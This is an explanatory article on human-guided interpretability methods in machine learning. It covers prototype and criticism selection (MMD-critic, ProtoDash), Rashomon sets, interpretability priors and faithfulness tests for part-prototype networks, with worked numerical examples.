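# Human-guided explanation methods: prototypes, criticisms and interpretability priors

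## What human-guided explanation means

Human-guided explanation methods are machine learning techniques that draw on people's sense of what is understandable. Some pick a few examples from a large collection to help a person grasp what it contains. Others steer training towards models (programs that learn from data to make predictions) that people can follow, or towards reasons that people accept. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for explanation to incompleteness in how goals are specified. People want a model to be safe or fair but often cannot write these goals as a quantity to optimise, so someone has to inspect the model's reasoning instead.

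A bird classifier is a small example of the difficulty. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here a photograph to one of 200 species. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) added a square to every training photograph of 100 species, using a different colour for each species, and left the test photographs clean. The resulting classifier relied on the squares. The square is a confounder, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for the prediction.

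Ordinary training does not prevent this. It adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the training labels. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a model gives the Rhinoceros Auklet a probability of 0.9 on an auklet photograph, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. The loss depends only on this probability, not on how the model computed it, so a model that relies on the horn on the auklet's bill can have the same loss as one that relies on the orange square. Test photographs without the squares would expose the difference, but test photographs usually come from the same source as the training ones, so they would have the squares too.

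### Where a person can step in

A person could, for example, look at well-chosen examples. A selection procedure picks a handful of auklet photographs, called prototypes, to represent all the others. It can also pick criticisms, which are real examples from a region that the prototypes represent badly. Someone who sees four auklets, each with an orange square in the picture, can suspect a problem without any statistics. If a few auklet photographs had no square, they might well appear among the criticisms.

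A person could also choose among finished models. For most tasks, many different models fit the data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model in a given class whose training loss is at most some threshold θ. In most of their experiments, Donnelly and colleagues set θ at 1.1 times the lowest loss they had found. If the set contains a model that gives the squares no weight, a person who knows about birds can pick that one, with little or no loss of accuracy. If it contains none, the person learns that no model in the class fits the data this well without using the squares.

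Or the person could correct the model's reasons. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of doing this. In one, an annotator marks the pixels in each photograph that should not matter, and training adds a penalty whenever those pixels influence the prediction. The other works in part-prototype networks, which classify images by comparing parts of the input with learned prototypical parts. The annotator can remove the learned part that shows the square, and retraining pushes the network away from anything resembling it. Bontempelli and colleagues favour this second method because removing a part covers every photograph in which the square appears, while a pixel mask covers only one.

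The human role differs between these methods. In prototype and criticism selection, an algorithm chooses examples by formula, and people view the results without influencing the choice. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) bases the method's design on psychological findings that people reason from examples and tend to over-generalise from them. In the other methods, people judge or correct the model. A researcher may judge once, in advance, by writing a formula that favours short decision trees, or people may judge each candidate model by trying to use it. Evidence that one method works is therefore weak evidence for methods that use people differently.

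### Kernels, likelihoods and priors

A procedure that selects examples needs a way to score how alike two of them are. A kernel is a function that gives two data points a similarity score. The Gaussian kernel is the usual example:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

Here x and y are lists of numbers that describe the two examples, ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them, and γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With γ = 1, identical points score 1, points at distance 1 score 0.37, and points at distance 2 score 0.02. With γ = 0.1, points at distance 2 score 0.67, so the choice of γ determines which points count as near. Kim and colleagues built their selection method, MMD-critic, on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of points calculated from averages of these scores. Bontempelli and colleagues give the same formula as one way for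 part-prototype networks to score how closely a patch of a photograph matches a learned part.

Choosing a model calls for different tools. The likelihood, written p(X|M), is the probability that model M gives to the observed data X. The prior, p(M), expresses a preference among models that someone holds before seeing the data. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, look for the model that maximises the product of the two:

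max over M of p(X|M) · p(M)

By Bayes' theorem, this product is proportional to the probability of the model given the data. Statisticians call the model with the largest product the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Suppose a long decision tree has a likelihood of 0.012 and a prior of 0.2, while a short tree has a likelihood of 0.010 and a prior of 0.6. The products are 0.0024 and 0.0060, so the short tree is chosen even though it fits the data slightly worse. If the long tree's likelihood were 0.050, its product would be 0.0100 and it would be chosen instead. The prior can therefore decide between models that fit about equally well, but a large enough difference in fit outweighs it.

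Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum to be minimized, −log p(X|M) − log p(M). With cross-entropy summed over the training examples, the first term is the training loss, and the second is a penalty on the model. Penalties on models and priors over models are therefore equivalent. Lage and colleagues cite the L1 penalty, which adds λ|w| to the loss for each weight w in a logistic regression. It corresponds to a Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−λ|w|), which peaks sharply at zero and favours models that ignore most of their input features.

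An interpretability prior is a preference of this kind for models that people can understand. It would not automatically fix the bird classifier. "Orange square means auklet" is about as short as a rule can be, and a prior that favors short rules may well rank it above a rule about bills and plumage. The prior would let a reader see the model's mistake, but someone would still have to object to it.

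### What counts as understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain, or to present in terms a human can understand. This is hard to measure, so the experiments mostly use a task called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if a classifier identifies bird species by the colour of a square added to the photograph, and an auklet photograph has another species' square, a person who understands the classifier will correctly predict the other species.

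Researchers score the task by accuracy, speed, or both. Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", and they recorded the share of correct answers and the minutes per question. Lage and colleagues used only time, so a model scores higher when people predict its label faster. Accuracy and speed can conflict, since extra material may help people answer correctly but also take longer to read.

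Participants can do well at this task without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanations reveal the output. LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, reports a predicted probability, and a participant can copy the answer from it. Participants can also rely on background knowledge. A good bird classifier is right most of the time, so a birdwatcher can predict most of its outputs without knowing how it works. A convincing experiment needs a comparison group that sees no explanation, or a fair number of inputs on which the model errs.

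Even a clean result in forward simulation doesn't show whether an explanation has other properties. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing two of these, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people, so an explanation can have either without the other.

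Part-prototype networks can give explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Such a network typically explains itself by drawing a box on the photograph, say around the bird's head, next to a similar head from the training set. The network computes the similarity deep in its layers, where each position already mixes in information from a wide area of the image. The comparison can therefore depend on pixels outside the box, although readers naturally take the box to show what the network compared. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this. The test finds the prototype that responds most strongly to a photograph, draws its box, and then searches for small changes to the pixels outside the box that weaken the response. Finding such a change shows that the box leaves out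 something that affects the response.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports such changes for ProtoPNet, the original network of this family, tested on bird photographs. With every pixel inside the box untouched, the network's strongest prototype response fell by 23.7 per cent on average, and its accuracy dropped from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. The paper gives almost the same figures for a different network, ProtoTree, so one of the two rows may have been copied by mistake. For a third network, TesNet, the response fell by only 3.4 per cent, yet accuracy still dropped by 5.8 points. The search looks for the most damaging changes, so an ordinary change of background would probably have less effect. The results still refute the natural reading of the box. They also support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that "inherent interpretability" is a claim to be checked like any other,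 since much of the appeal of part-prototype networks is that they are self-explanatory by design.

Researchers disagree about whether people can help check an explanation's faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think human judgement should play no part, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) accepts forward simulation, with caveats, as evidence about faithfulness as well as intelligibility. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) goes further and calls it a potentially rigorous test of faithfulness.

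The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies fully when people rate how good an explanation seems, whereas in forward simulation the model's real outputs decide which answers are right. Forward simulation still relies on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves identify, that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. The squares show how this assumption can fail. People who are told that the classifier looks for a horn on the bill will predict its outputs almost perfectly on training photographs of auklets, because horn and square always occur together there. Their predictions will fail once the squares are swapped between species. Forward simulation can therefore catch an unfaithful explanation only on inputs where the stated reason and the real one would lead to different outputs.

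Trust is different again, because it is an attitude of the user. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat it as a separate goal, like fairness, privacy and reliability, that interpretability may help people check. A plausible explanation can raise trust whether or not that trust is warranted. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation as the model's actual reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

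An explanation can also improve users' decisions without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words are random.

### Explaining the data and explaining the model

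All of this assumes that there is a model to be faithful to, but some of the methods have none. Kim and colleagues open their slides with the question "What's the data like?", asked of someone who has just received a billion images. MMD-critic takes a set of points and a kernel and returns prototypes and criticisms, without needing a classifier. In their experiment on people, participants assigned a new picture to one of several groups. The format resembles forward simulation, but a high score meant that participants had learned what the groups looked like, so the test measured their understanding of a dataset.

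Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, observe that researchers mostly select prototypes without using the model. Whether the model affects the selection depends largely on where one measures similarity. Distances between raw inputs reflect only the data. If one instead measures distances between the numbers that a trained network computes in its last hidden layer, two photographs are close when the network represents them alike. Poché and colleagues add that it remains doubtful how well such distances reflect a model's inner workings. Kim and colleagues ran their method on pictures that a neural network had encoded, but they used the network to describe the pictures. They listed the use of model-dependent kernels to evaluate models as future work.

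The literature often doesn't distinguish methods that explain a model from methods that don't. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as an interface that people can understand and that is an accurate proxy for the AI system. They list MMD-critic among the methods for explaining black boxes, although its output need not be a proxy for any system.

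Prototypes chosen from the training photographs would show orange squares on the auklets even if the classifier made no use of the squares. Readers could see from them that the classifier might have learned to rely on the squares, but finding out whether it did would require an explanation of the classifier.

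## Prototypes: examples that represent the data

Kim and colleagues select prototypes from the dataset itself, aiming for a set whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the data. The value of each prototype therefore depends on the others in the set. Even a highly typical photograph of an auklet on the water may be a poor choice if the set already has three like it.

### From MMD to a score

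"Close" here means a small maximum mean discrepancy. Behind a kernel such as the Gaussian stands a function φ that turns each data point into a long list of numbers, so that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) (multiply matching entries and add up the results). MMD is the distance between the average of φ over all the data and the average of φ over the prototypes. The squared distance between two lists a and b is a·a − 2a·b + b·b. For n data points and a set S of m prototypes, this gives

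MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j in S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ_{i in S} Σ_{j in S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Only similarity scores appear in the formula, so nobody has to compute φ. The first term is the average similarity between all pairs of data points, which stays the same whatever the choice of prototypes. Subtracting MMD² from it leaves a score to maximise:

J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j in S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ_{i in S} Σ_{j in S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

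In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) calls the two parts relevancy and redundancy. Relevancy is twice the average similarity between the prototypes and the data, so it rewards prototypes from crowded regions. Redundancy is the average similarity among the prototypes, including each one's similarity to itself, and it penalises near-duplicates.

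Checking every possible set is hopeless even for small datasets, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues use a greedy search, which needs only 955 evaluations of the score for the same task:

1. Fix the number of prototypes, m, and start with an empty set.
2. For each data point outside the set, calculate the score that the set would have with that point added.
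3. Add the point that gives the highest score, even if the score goes down.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has m members.

In a small example, four data points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the kernel exp(−(x−y)²) measures their similarity. Points 1 apart have a similarity of 0.37, the points at 0 and 2 have a similarity of 0.02, and the point at 6 has almost no similarity to any point but itself.

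| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| 0 (or 2) | 0.69 | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 0 (or 1 and 2) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The search picks 1 first, because it lies in the middle of the cluster. It then picks 6. Adding 0 or 2 instead would give more relevance, but both are so similar to 1 that the redundancy cancels the gain.

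The method works as hoped until the last row, where the pair 0 and 2 scores exactly as well as 1 and 6 even though it ignores the outlying point. They tie because, when the prototypes make up half the data, the formula reduces to the average similarity between chosen and unchosen points, which stays the same if the two halves are swapped. The underlying reason is that every prototype counts equally. With 1 and 6 as prototypes, the point 6 makes up half of the summary but only a quarter of the data, which makes the pair's score worse.

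In a third step, the greedy search adds 0 or 2 and reaches 0.27, but the best set of three is 0, 2 and 6, at 0.29. The search cannot find that set because it never drops the 1 it started with.

### What the guarantee is worth

Kim and colleagues justify the greedy search with a 1978 theorem about scores with three properties. The score is normalised if the empty set gets 0, and monotone if adding a point never lowers it. It is submodular if adding a point to a small set raises the score at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the small one. For such scores, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best score possible with m points. Gao (2017), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, adds that no fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The three-point set above reached 93 per cent of the best possible score.

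J has these properties only under conditions on the kernel. All similarities must be non-negative, every point must have the same similarity k* to itself, and no two different points may have a similarity above

k* / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3)

With n = 100 and k* = 1, the limit is 1/1,019,797. For a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, every pair of points must then be at least 3.7 apart. The four-point example fails the condition because neighbouring points have a similarity of 0.37, far above its limit of 1/85.

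Szabó (2017), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, points out that a Gaussian kernel can always meet the limit if the data points are distinct, because a large enough γ pushes the similarity between any two of them towards zero. The documentation for *MMDCritic*, in the software library Xplique, states that the Gaussian kernel meets the limit but omits the condition that γ must be large enough for the dataset.

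With a γ that large, points barely resemble one another, so the guarantee covers cases in which the choice of prototypes hardly matters. Relevance is about 2/n and redundancy about 1/m, whichever points are in the set. For n = 100, the scores of any two sets of the same size differ by less than three millionths. Any ten prototypes score about −0.08, so picking them at random would work as well as the greedy search.

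The first step can also lower the score. The empty set scores 0 by definition, and the best single prototype in the example scored −0.13. A single prototype scores below zero whenever its average similarity to the data, itself included, is under one half (for the point 1 it is 0.43). The drop is larger with kernels that satisfy the paper's conditions. With n = 100, the first prototype scores about −0.98, and the score stays negative until half of the dataset is in the set. So J isn't monotone, and the promise, taken literally, is false. With a limit of ten prototypes, the best permitted set is the empty one, which scores 0, but the greedy search returns a set that scores −0.08.

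The paper's conditions do not address this. In Szabó's presentation of the proof, the step that establishes monotonicity divides by a quantity assumed to be positive, but that quantity is zero for the empty set. The argument therefore covers only additions to a non-empty set. A weaker guarantee still holds. If the first prototype is taken as given, the greedy search achieves at least 63 per cent of the largest improvement that m − 1 further prototypes could bring.

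This does little harm in practice, because people only ask for summaries that contain examples. But it means the method has to be justified by how it performs on data.

### The test on handwritten digits

Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes by using them to classify scanned digits from US postal codes. The classifier gives each new digit the label of the nearest prototype, so it does well only if the prototypes cover the different ways people write each digit. The comparison included the older clustering method k-medoids and the method that Bien and Tibshirani had tried on the same digits in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* (2011).

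MMD-critic did about as well as competing methods or better. Its advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes, which are the ones a person would look at. As Jitkrittum explains, the paper used two versions of the kernel. The "global" version is the ordinary Gaussian, applied to raw pixels. The "local" version uses the labels to set the similarity between digits of different classes to zero. The global version did slightly better, even though it doesn't use the labels.

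The test is limited evidence about explanation, for two reasons. The error curves extend to about 4,000 prototypes out of 7,291 training images, which is more than any reader will look at. Nearest-prototype accuracy also shows only that an algorithm can use the examples. The paper includes a small pilot study of whether people can.

### Other ways to choose representatives

Cluster centres are the most familiar alternative. The k-means algorithm divides the data into k groups and represents each by its average. With one group, the four points get a centre at 2.25, where there is no data point. For handwritten digits, the average is a blurred image, not a digit that someone wrote. Bien and Tibshirani note that if each data point stands for an English word, the average is a mixture of hundreds of words, from which a reader learns very little.

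K-medoids avoids this by requiring each centre to be a data point. It minimises the total distance from every point to its nearest centre. In the example, this total is 2 for the centres 1 and 6 and 5 for 0 and 2, so k-medoids ranks the first pair higher, whereas the two pairs tied under MMD. However, k-medoids is more sensitive to extremes. If the point 6 moved to 600, the MMD scores would stay practically the same, because its similarity to the other points is already close to zero. Under k-medoids, leaving that point unrepresented would add 598 to the total distance instead of 4.

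Bien and Tibshirani draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate prototype. They look for the set of balls that minimises the number of points not covered by a ball of their own class, plus the number of times a ball covers a point of the wrong class, plus a small penalty λ per prototype. The procedure stops by itself when adding another ball would not reduce this total. With a radius of 1.5 and all four example points in one class, it would choose 1, then 6, and stop.

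A useful side effect of the fixed radius is that varied classes get more prototypes, whereas with k-medoids the user has to decide how many each class gets. In the most accurate solution on the postal digits, the method kept 661 of the 731 twos but only 7 of the 1,005 ones, since people write ones in much the same way. This solution made about 50 errors on 2,007 test images, against 62 for a classifier that kept every training image, though Bien and Tibshirani warn that the figure is optimistic because they picked the solution by its test error. With 3,372 prototypes, it is also hardly a summary, and all but the first 458 cover no new point except themselves.

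A larger family of methods selects examples to shrink a training set, and these methods often choose atypical ones. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck, 2026) states that the central principle of all prototype methods is that points near the boundary between classes matter most. That describes many methods that compress data for a classifier, but it doesn't fit MMD-critic, whose global version doesn't use class labels. Bien and Tibshirani also contrast their method with those that keep boundary cases. The auklets most easily mistaken for puffins are poor examples for someone who wants to learn what an auklet looks like.

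Eckert and colleagues propose two prototype selectors based on the clusters and loops that persist when one views the data at coarser and coarser scales. One keeps both typical points and boundary points, while the other concentrates on the boundary. On fifteen datasets, the boundary selector preserved the loops better on average than any of seven older methods. As training sets for classifiers, though, each selector's choices came first in only about a tenth of the comparisons. Preserving the shape of the data and supporting accurate predictions seem to be different goals, and neither is the same as being easy for a person to learn from.

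### Weighted prototypes

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) keeps the MMD objective but gives each prototype a non-negative weight, which indicates how much of the data it represents. The weights also fix both oddities of the four-point example.

MMD-critic gives each of its m prototypes the weight 1/m, while ProtoDash looks for the weights that minimise MMD². For prototypes 1 and 6 these are 0.43 and 0.25, so point 6 no longer counts for as much as the cluster, and the score rises from 0.18 to 0.25. The pair 0 and 2 reaches only 0.24 with its own best weights, so the two pairs no longer tie. The first prototype no longer lowers the score either, because its weight can shrink to suit the data. Prototype 1 alone scores 0.19 with a weight of 0.43, compared with −0.13 with a weight of 1. Adding a prototype can never lower the score, since its weight can be set to zero.

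ProtoDash works in three steps, which it repeats until it has enough prototypes:

1. For each candidate, calculate its average similarity to the data, minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes already in the set.
2. Add the candidate for which this difference is largest.
3. Recalculate all the weights.

In the example, ProtoDash first selects point 1, which has an average similarity of 0.43. It then selects point 6, which has a difference of 0.25, compared with 0.19 for points 0 and 2. A slower variant, ProtoGreedy, calculates the best weights for every candidate before choosing one. On a retailer's data, ProtoDash was more than three times as fast as ProtoGreedy and almost as accurate.

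ProtoDash's guarantee is weaker because its weighted score is only "weakly" submodular, meaning that a group of points may add more together than its members would add one at a time, but only up to some factor. The guaranteed share of the best score is 1 − exp(−3cγ/4C). Here γ is the submodularity ratio (not the width of the kernel), which equals 1 or more for a submodular score, and c and C are bounds on how sharply the score curves as the weights change. If c is half of C, the paper's theory guarantees a γ of at least one half, which gives a guaranteed share of 17 per cent. Near-duplicates in the data push c, and therefore the guaranteed share, towards zero. Unlike the 63 per cent guarantee, however, this one holds for any symmetric positive definite kernel, including kernels wide enough to be useful.

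ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues selected 200 prototypes from 1,500 handwritten digits to represent a target set, and raised the share of a single digit in the target from 10 to 100 per cent. K-medoids did slightly better when the target was balanced, but ProtoDash did much better as the target became skewed. MMD-critic and k-medoids did not use the target to choose prototypes in this comparison, so the result mostly shows the value of taking the target into account.

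The retail test had a more striking result. The method selected the regular customers who best represented members of the retailer's loyalty scheme. Of the 100 customers with the largest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year. The year before, the researchers knew of only 9,878 customers, out of roughly 80 million, who had moved from regular customer to member. This is good evidence that the weights identify informative cases, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the customers better.

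### The kernel decides what is typical

Every method above uses a measure of similarity that somebody has to choose, and it is fair to object that this choice largely determines which prototypes are chosen. On the four points, MMD-critic with γ = 1 picks 1 and then 6. With γ = 0.01, points that are far apart count as similar, and it picks 2, the data point closest to the overall average, and then 1, leaving out the outlier. The scores can't be used to choose between the two summaries, because a wider kernel raises all of them (the single prototype 2 now scores 0.90).

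Comparing photographs also requires choosing how to represent each image. For its dog pictures, the 2016 paper measured similarity on 2,048 numbers that a neural network had computed for each image. If those numbers capture little about posture, the prototypes will show little about how posture varies in the data. Jitkrittum lists the effect of this representation among the open questions. The 2016 paper leaves the choice of kernel to future work.

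Every summary relies on some notion of similarity, even when an expert picks the examples by hand. But the expert's notion is at least a human one, and prototypes are meant to help humans understand the data. A similarity measure is easier to defend when it is chosen for a reason one can state. For the postal digits, Bien and Tibshirani used a distance that ignores small changes in the thickness and slant of a stroke, because such changes do not alter which digit it is. For proteins, they counted the short sequences that two molecules share. Gurumoorthy and colleagues set the width of their kernel by cross-validation, which favours whatever width gives the best predictions on held-out data.

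Because these reasons differ, the prototypes will differ too. A reader who sees the examples without knowing the measure used to select them cannot tell in what respect they are typical. It would help to run the selection with several kernels and see which prototypes recur, but the studies discussed here do not report such a check.

### Rows of a table

Choosing a distance measure is especially difficult for tables, where each data point is a row of different kinds of quantities. Suppose the columns are age in years and income in euros. If distance is computed from the raw numbers, two people of the same age whose incomes differ by €1,000 are 25 times as far apart as two people with the same income whose ages differ by 40 years. Rescaling the columns changes this ratio, and categories such as occupation have no natural distance.

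One solution is to derive the similarity measure from the model. In a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, two rows count as similar if many of the trees send them to the same leaf. Prototypes chosen with this measure show how the forest groups the data. To check the prototypes, researchers build a stand-in classifier that gives each new row the label of its nearest prototype. They then measure its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same label as the forest.

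Even well-chosen rows may be hard to read. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that prototypes should be used more to explain models of tabular data, but that parts of rows would serve people better than whole ones. People can take in a photograph at a glance, but they have to read a row of 500 columns one entry at a time, and working memory holds only about seven items. A prototypical part would be a short combination of conditions, such as a home of at least 250 square metres, within two kilometres of the centre and built since 2020, which a reader can grasp as a single idea, "luxury property". Readers can also easily spot a part that shows something is wrong, such as a credit model combining an applicant's ID number with the time of day.

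Showing whole rows also creates a privacy risk, because a prototype from a hospital's records describes a real patient. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest synthetic prototypes with mathematical privacy guarantees. These would protect the patient, but they would no longer be real cases, as prototypes are and cluster centres need not be.

The argument for parts is plausible, and strongest for very wide tables, since a table with eight columns leaves little to cut. So far, though, there is little evidence for it. Part-prototype networks rely on image patches, but the columns of a table have no neighbours to form a patch with, and Karolczak and Stefanowski know of only a few specialised attempts for tables. There are no tabular benchmarks with known correct parts, and they concede that the claimed benefits for human thinking remain largely unproven in applied settings. The user study they cite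 in favour of examples over feature scores covered images, text and audio.

In *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), the same two researchers try a compromise that keeps the whole row and highlights some of its features. Their method scores how much each feature contributed to the forest's prediction, both for the row being explained and for its nearest prototype, and marks the features that matter in both. They have good reason to keep the unmarked values, because without them the trees might send the prototype to different leaves and even assign it to another class. Parts have the same problem, at least when the model being explained uses the whole row.

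They also changed how the method selects prototypes, adding a term to the k-medoids objective that is meant to make the important features more varied. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, the old objective led to a prototype that shared only glucose as an important feature, while the new one led to a prototype that shared glucose, age and family history. But the added term is puzzling because, as written, it penalizes prototypes for sharing important features with the rows they represent, and the method is meant to show those shared features.

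The new objective tended to achieve higher fidelity across six datasets, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.068). On a dataset of airline passengers, fidelity fell from 0.94 to 0.86 for one of the three selection algorithms. The comparison also favors the new objective because it has extra settings, and the reported results use the settings with the highest fidelity on the test data. Karolczak and Stefanowski say a user study is the crucial next step.

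### Scoring the prototypes

With so many methods and so few user studies, a standard set of measurements would be useful. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, propose one called ProtoScore. It rates a set of prototypes on nine properties from 0 to 1 and averages the results. Three of the nine give the flavour:

- Correctness is the share of data points for which the model makes the same prediction as for the prototype that represents them.
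- Compactness is exp(−0.08(M − 1)) for M prototypes, which gives 0.79 for four prototypes and 0.49 for ten.
- Input completeness is the share of clusters in the data that have a prototype near their centre.

Others cover, for instance, whether the prototypes survive retraining and whether a little noise in the input changes which prototype is nearest.

Monke and colleagues compared two prototype methods on heartbeat recordings, training five models with each. One method scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall and the other between 0.56 and 0.64. The highest overall score they found on any dataset was 0.76. Three models of the weaker method scored 1.00 for correctness but 0.00 for input completeness, because their prototypes always matched the model's predictions but never lay near the centre of a cluster. Such prototypes may explain the classifier's output well while giving a poor picture of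 the data. Averaging the two scores hides this, and Monke and colleagues warn that totals can mask weaknesses.

The scores also depend on a measure of similarity. ProtoScore uses ordinary distances in a network's internal representation, so it cannot rate prototypes that come without such a network. Several of its formulas have the form exp(−distance), which makes them sensitive to scale. If a network's representation were twice as large but the network otherwise behaved identically, a confidence score of 0.55 would fall to 0.30 under the published formula. Karolczak and Stefanowski object in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that ProtoScore prioritizes how well prototypes separate the classes over how well they cover the data.

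Monke and colleagues present the framework as a way to decide which explanations are worth testing in a user study. They leave out properties that only people can judge, such as whether an explanation fits what its reader already knows.

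## Criticisms: examples that the prototypes miss

Prototypes favour crowded regions of the data, so a short list of them leaves out much of what is rare. Kim and colleagues argue that such a list is seldom enough for people to form a good mental model of complex data. Their argument has four steps:

1. People understand complex things through examples.
2. People who see only typical examples over-generalise, assuming that what these examples share holds for everything.
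3. Seeing exceptions corrects this.
4. An algorithm can find suitable exceptions.

If all four claims hold, a summary of a dataset should contain both prototypes and criticisms. In their slides, Kim and colleagues support the claim about examples with research on complex decisions, including a study of firefighters. Their evidence for over-generalisation is weaker. They call it "consistent with evolutionary theory", but that doesn't show that people over-generalise from prototypes chosen by an algorithm.

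Whether exceptions help may depend on when people see them. In *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021) had participants sort pictures of flowers by whether they prefer sun or shade, with feedback after each answer. Most flowers followed a rule, but each category had one exception that looked more like the typical flower of the other category. One group saw the exceptions from the first of three learning blocks, and the other from the second.

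In a final test without feedback, the group that saw the exceptions later rather than earlier classified them correctly about 68 per cent of the time, as estimated by the fitted statistical model. The other group was correct about 53 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing between two categories. Seeing the exceptions later also improved accuracy on the typical flowers. However, a later analysis found that the improvement on exceptions came from only one of the two exception flowers.

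This gives the third step qualified support, because people may learn little from exceptions they see too early. MMD-critic users usually see prototypes and criticisms together and can compare the pictures side by side, while participants in the flower experiment saw one flower at a time and had to rely on memory. A useful experiment could test whether readers do better if they study the prototypes first.

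### From model criticism to the witness function

The word "criticism" comes from the statistical term "model criticism", which means checking where a fitted model misrepresents the data. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) takes the term from the statistician George Box. Usually the statistician picks a quantity, such as the largest value, and calculates it for the real data and for data simulated from the model. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the model has a flaw. The main difficulty is knowing which quantity to pick.

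Lloyd and Ghahramani use MMD to pick it. MMD has a second definition, equivalent to the one based on average similarity. Take any function that assigns a number to each point, and subtract its average over one set of points from its average over the other. MMD is the largest difference that any function of limited size can produce, where the kernel determines how to measure size. The function that produces it is, up to a scaling factor, the witness function. For n data points and a set S of m prototypes, it is

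f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ_{j in S} k(x, xⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity of x to the data, which estimates how densely the data lie around x. The second does the same for the prototypes. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent the region around x, and a negative value means that they over-represent it. The average of f over the data minus its average over the prototypes equals MMD², so the witness function breaks the distance down into contributions from individual points.

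Lloyd and Ghahramani tried this on 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light. They fitted a normal distribution, drew 1,000 points from it and compared these with the measurements. The witness function showed that the model put too little weight in the centre and too much on either side, because two outliers had stretched the fitted curve.

Kim and colleagues say their work was motivated by Bayesian model criticism. They treat the prototypes as if they were data simulated from a model, so the model fails on the examples that the prototypes miss.

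### Scoring and choosing criticisms

In the four-point example from the previous section, the data lie at 0, 1, 2 and 6. The witness values depend on which prototypes the greedy search has chosen so far:

| Prototypes | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(6) | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.57 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0 or 2 |
| 1, 6 and 0 | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 2 |

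The criticism is the point outside the prototype set with the largest absolute witness value. With one prototype, it is the isolated point 6. If the user allows a second prototype, 6 becomes that prototype, and the criticism is 0 or 2, both of which belong to the main cluster. With a third, a tie-break alone makes one of these two points a prototype and the other a criticism, since they are mirror images of each other.

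Whether a point is a criticism depends on which prototypes were chosen. The label means that this particular set of prototypes represents the data around the point badly, and the size of the set is usually arbitrary. The method also has no threshold for what counts as a criticism, so it returns as many as the user requests, however well the prototypes cover the data.

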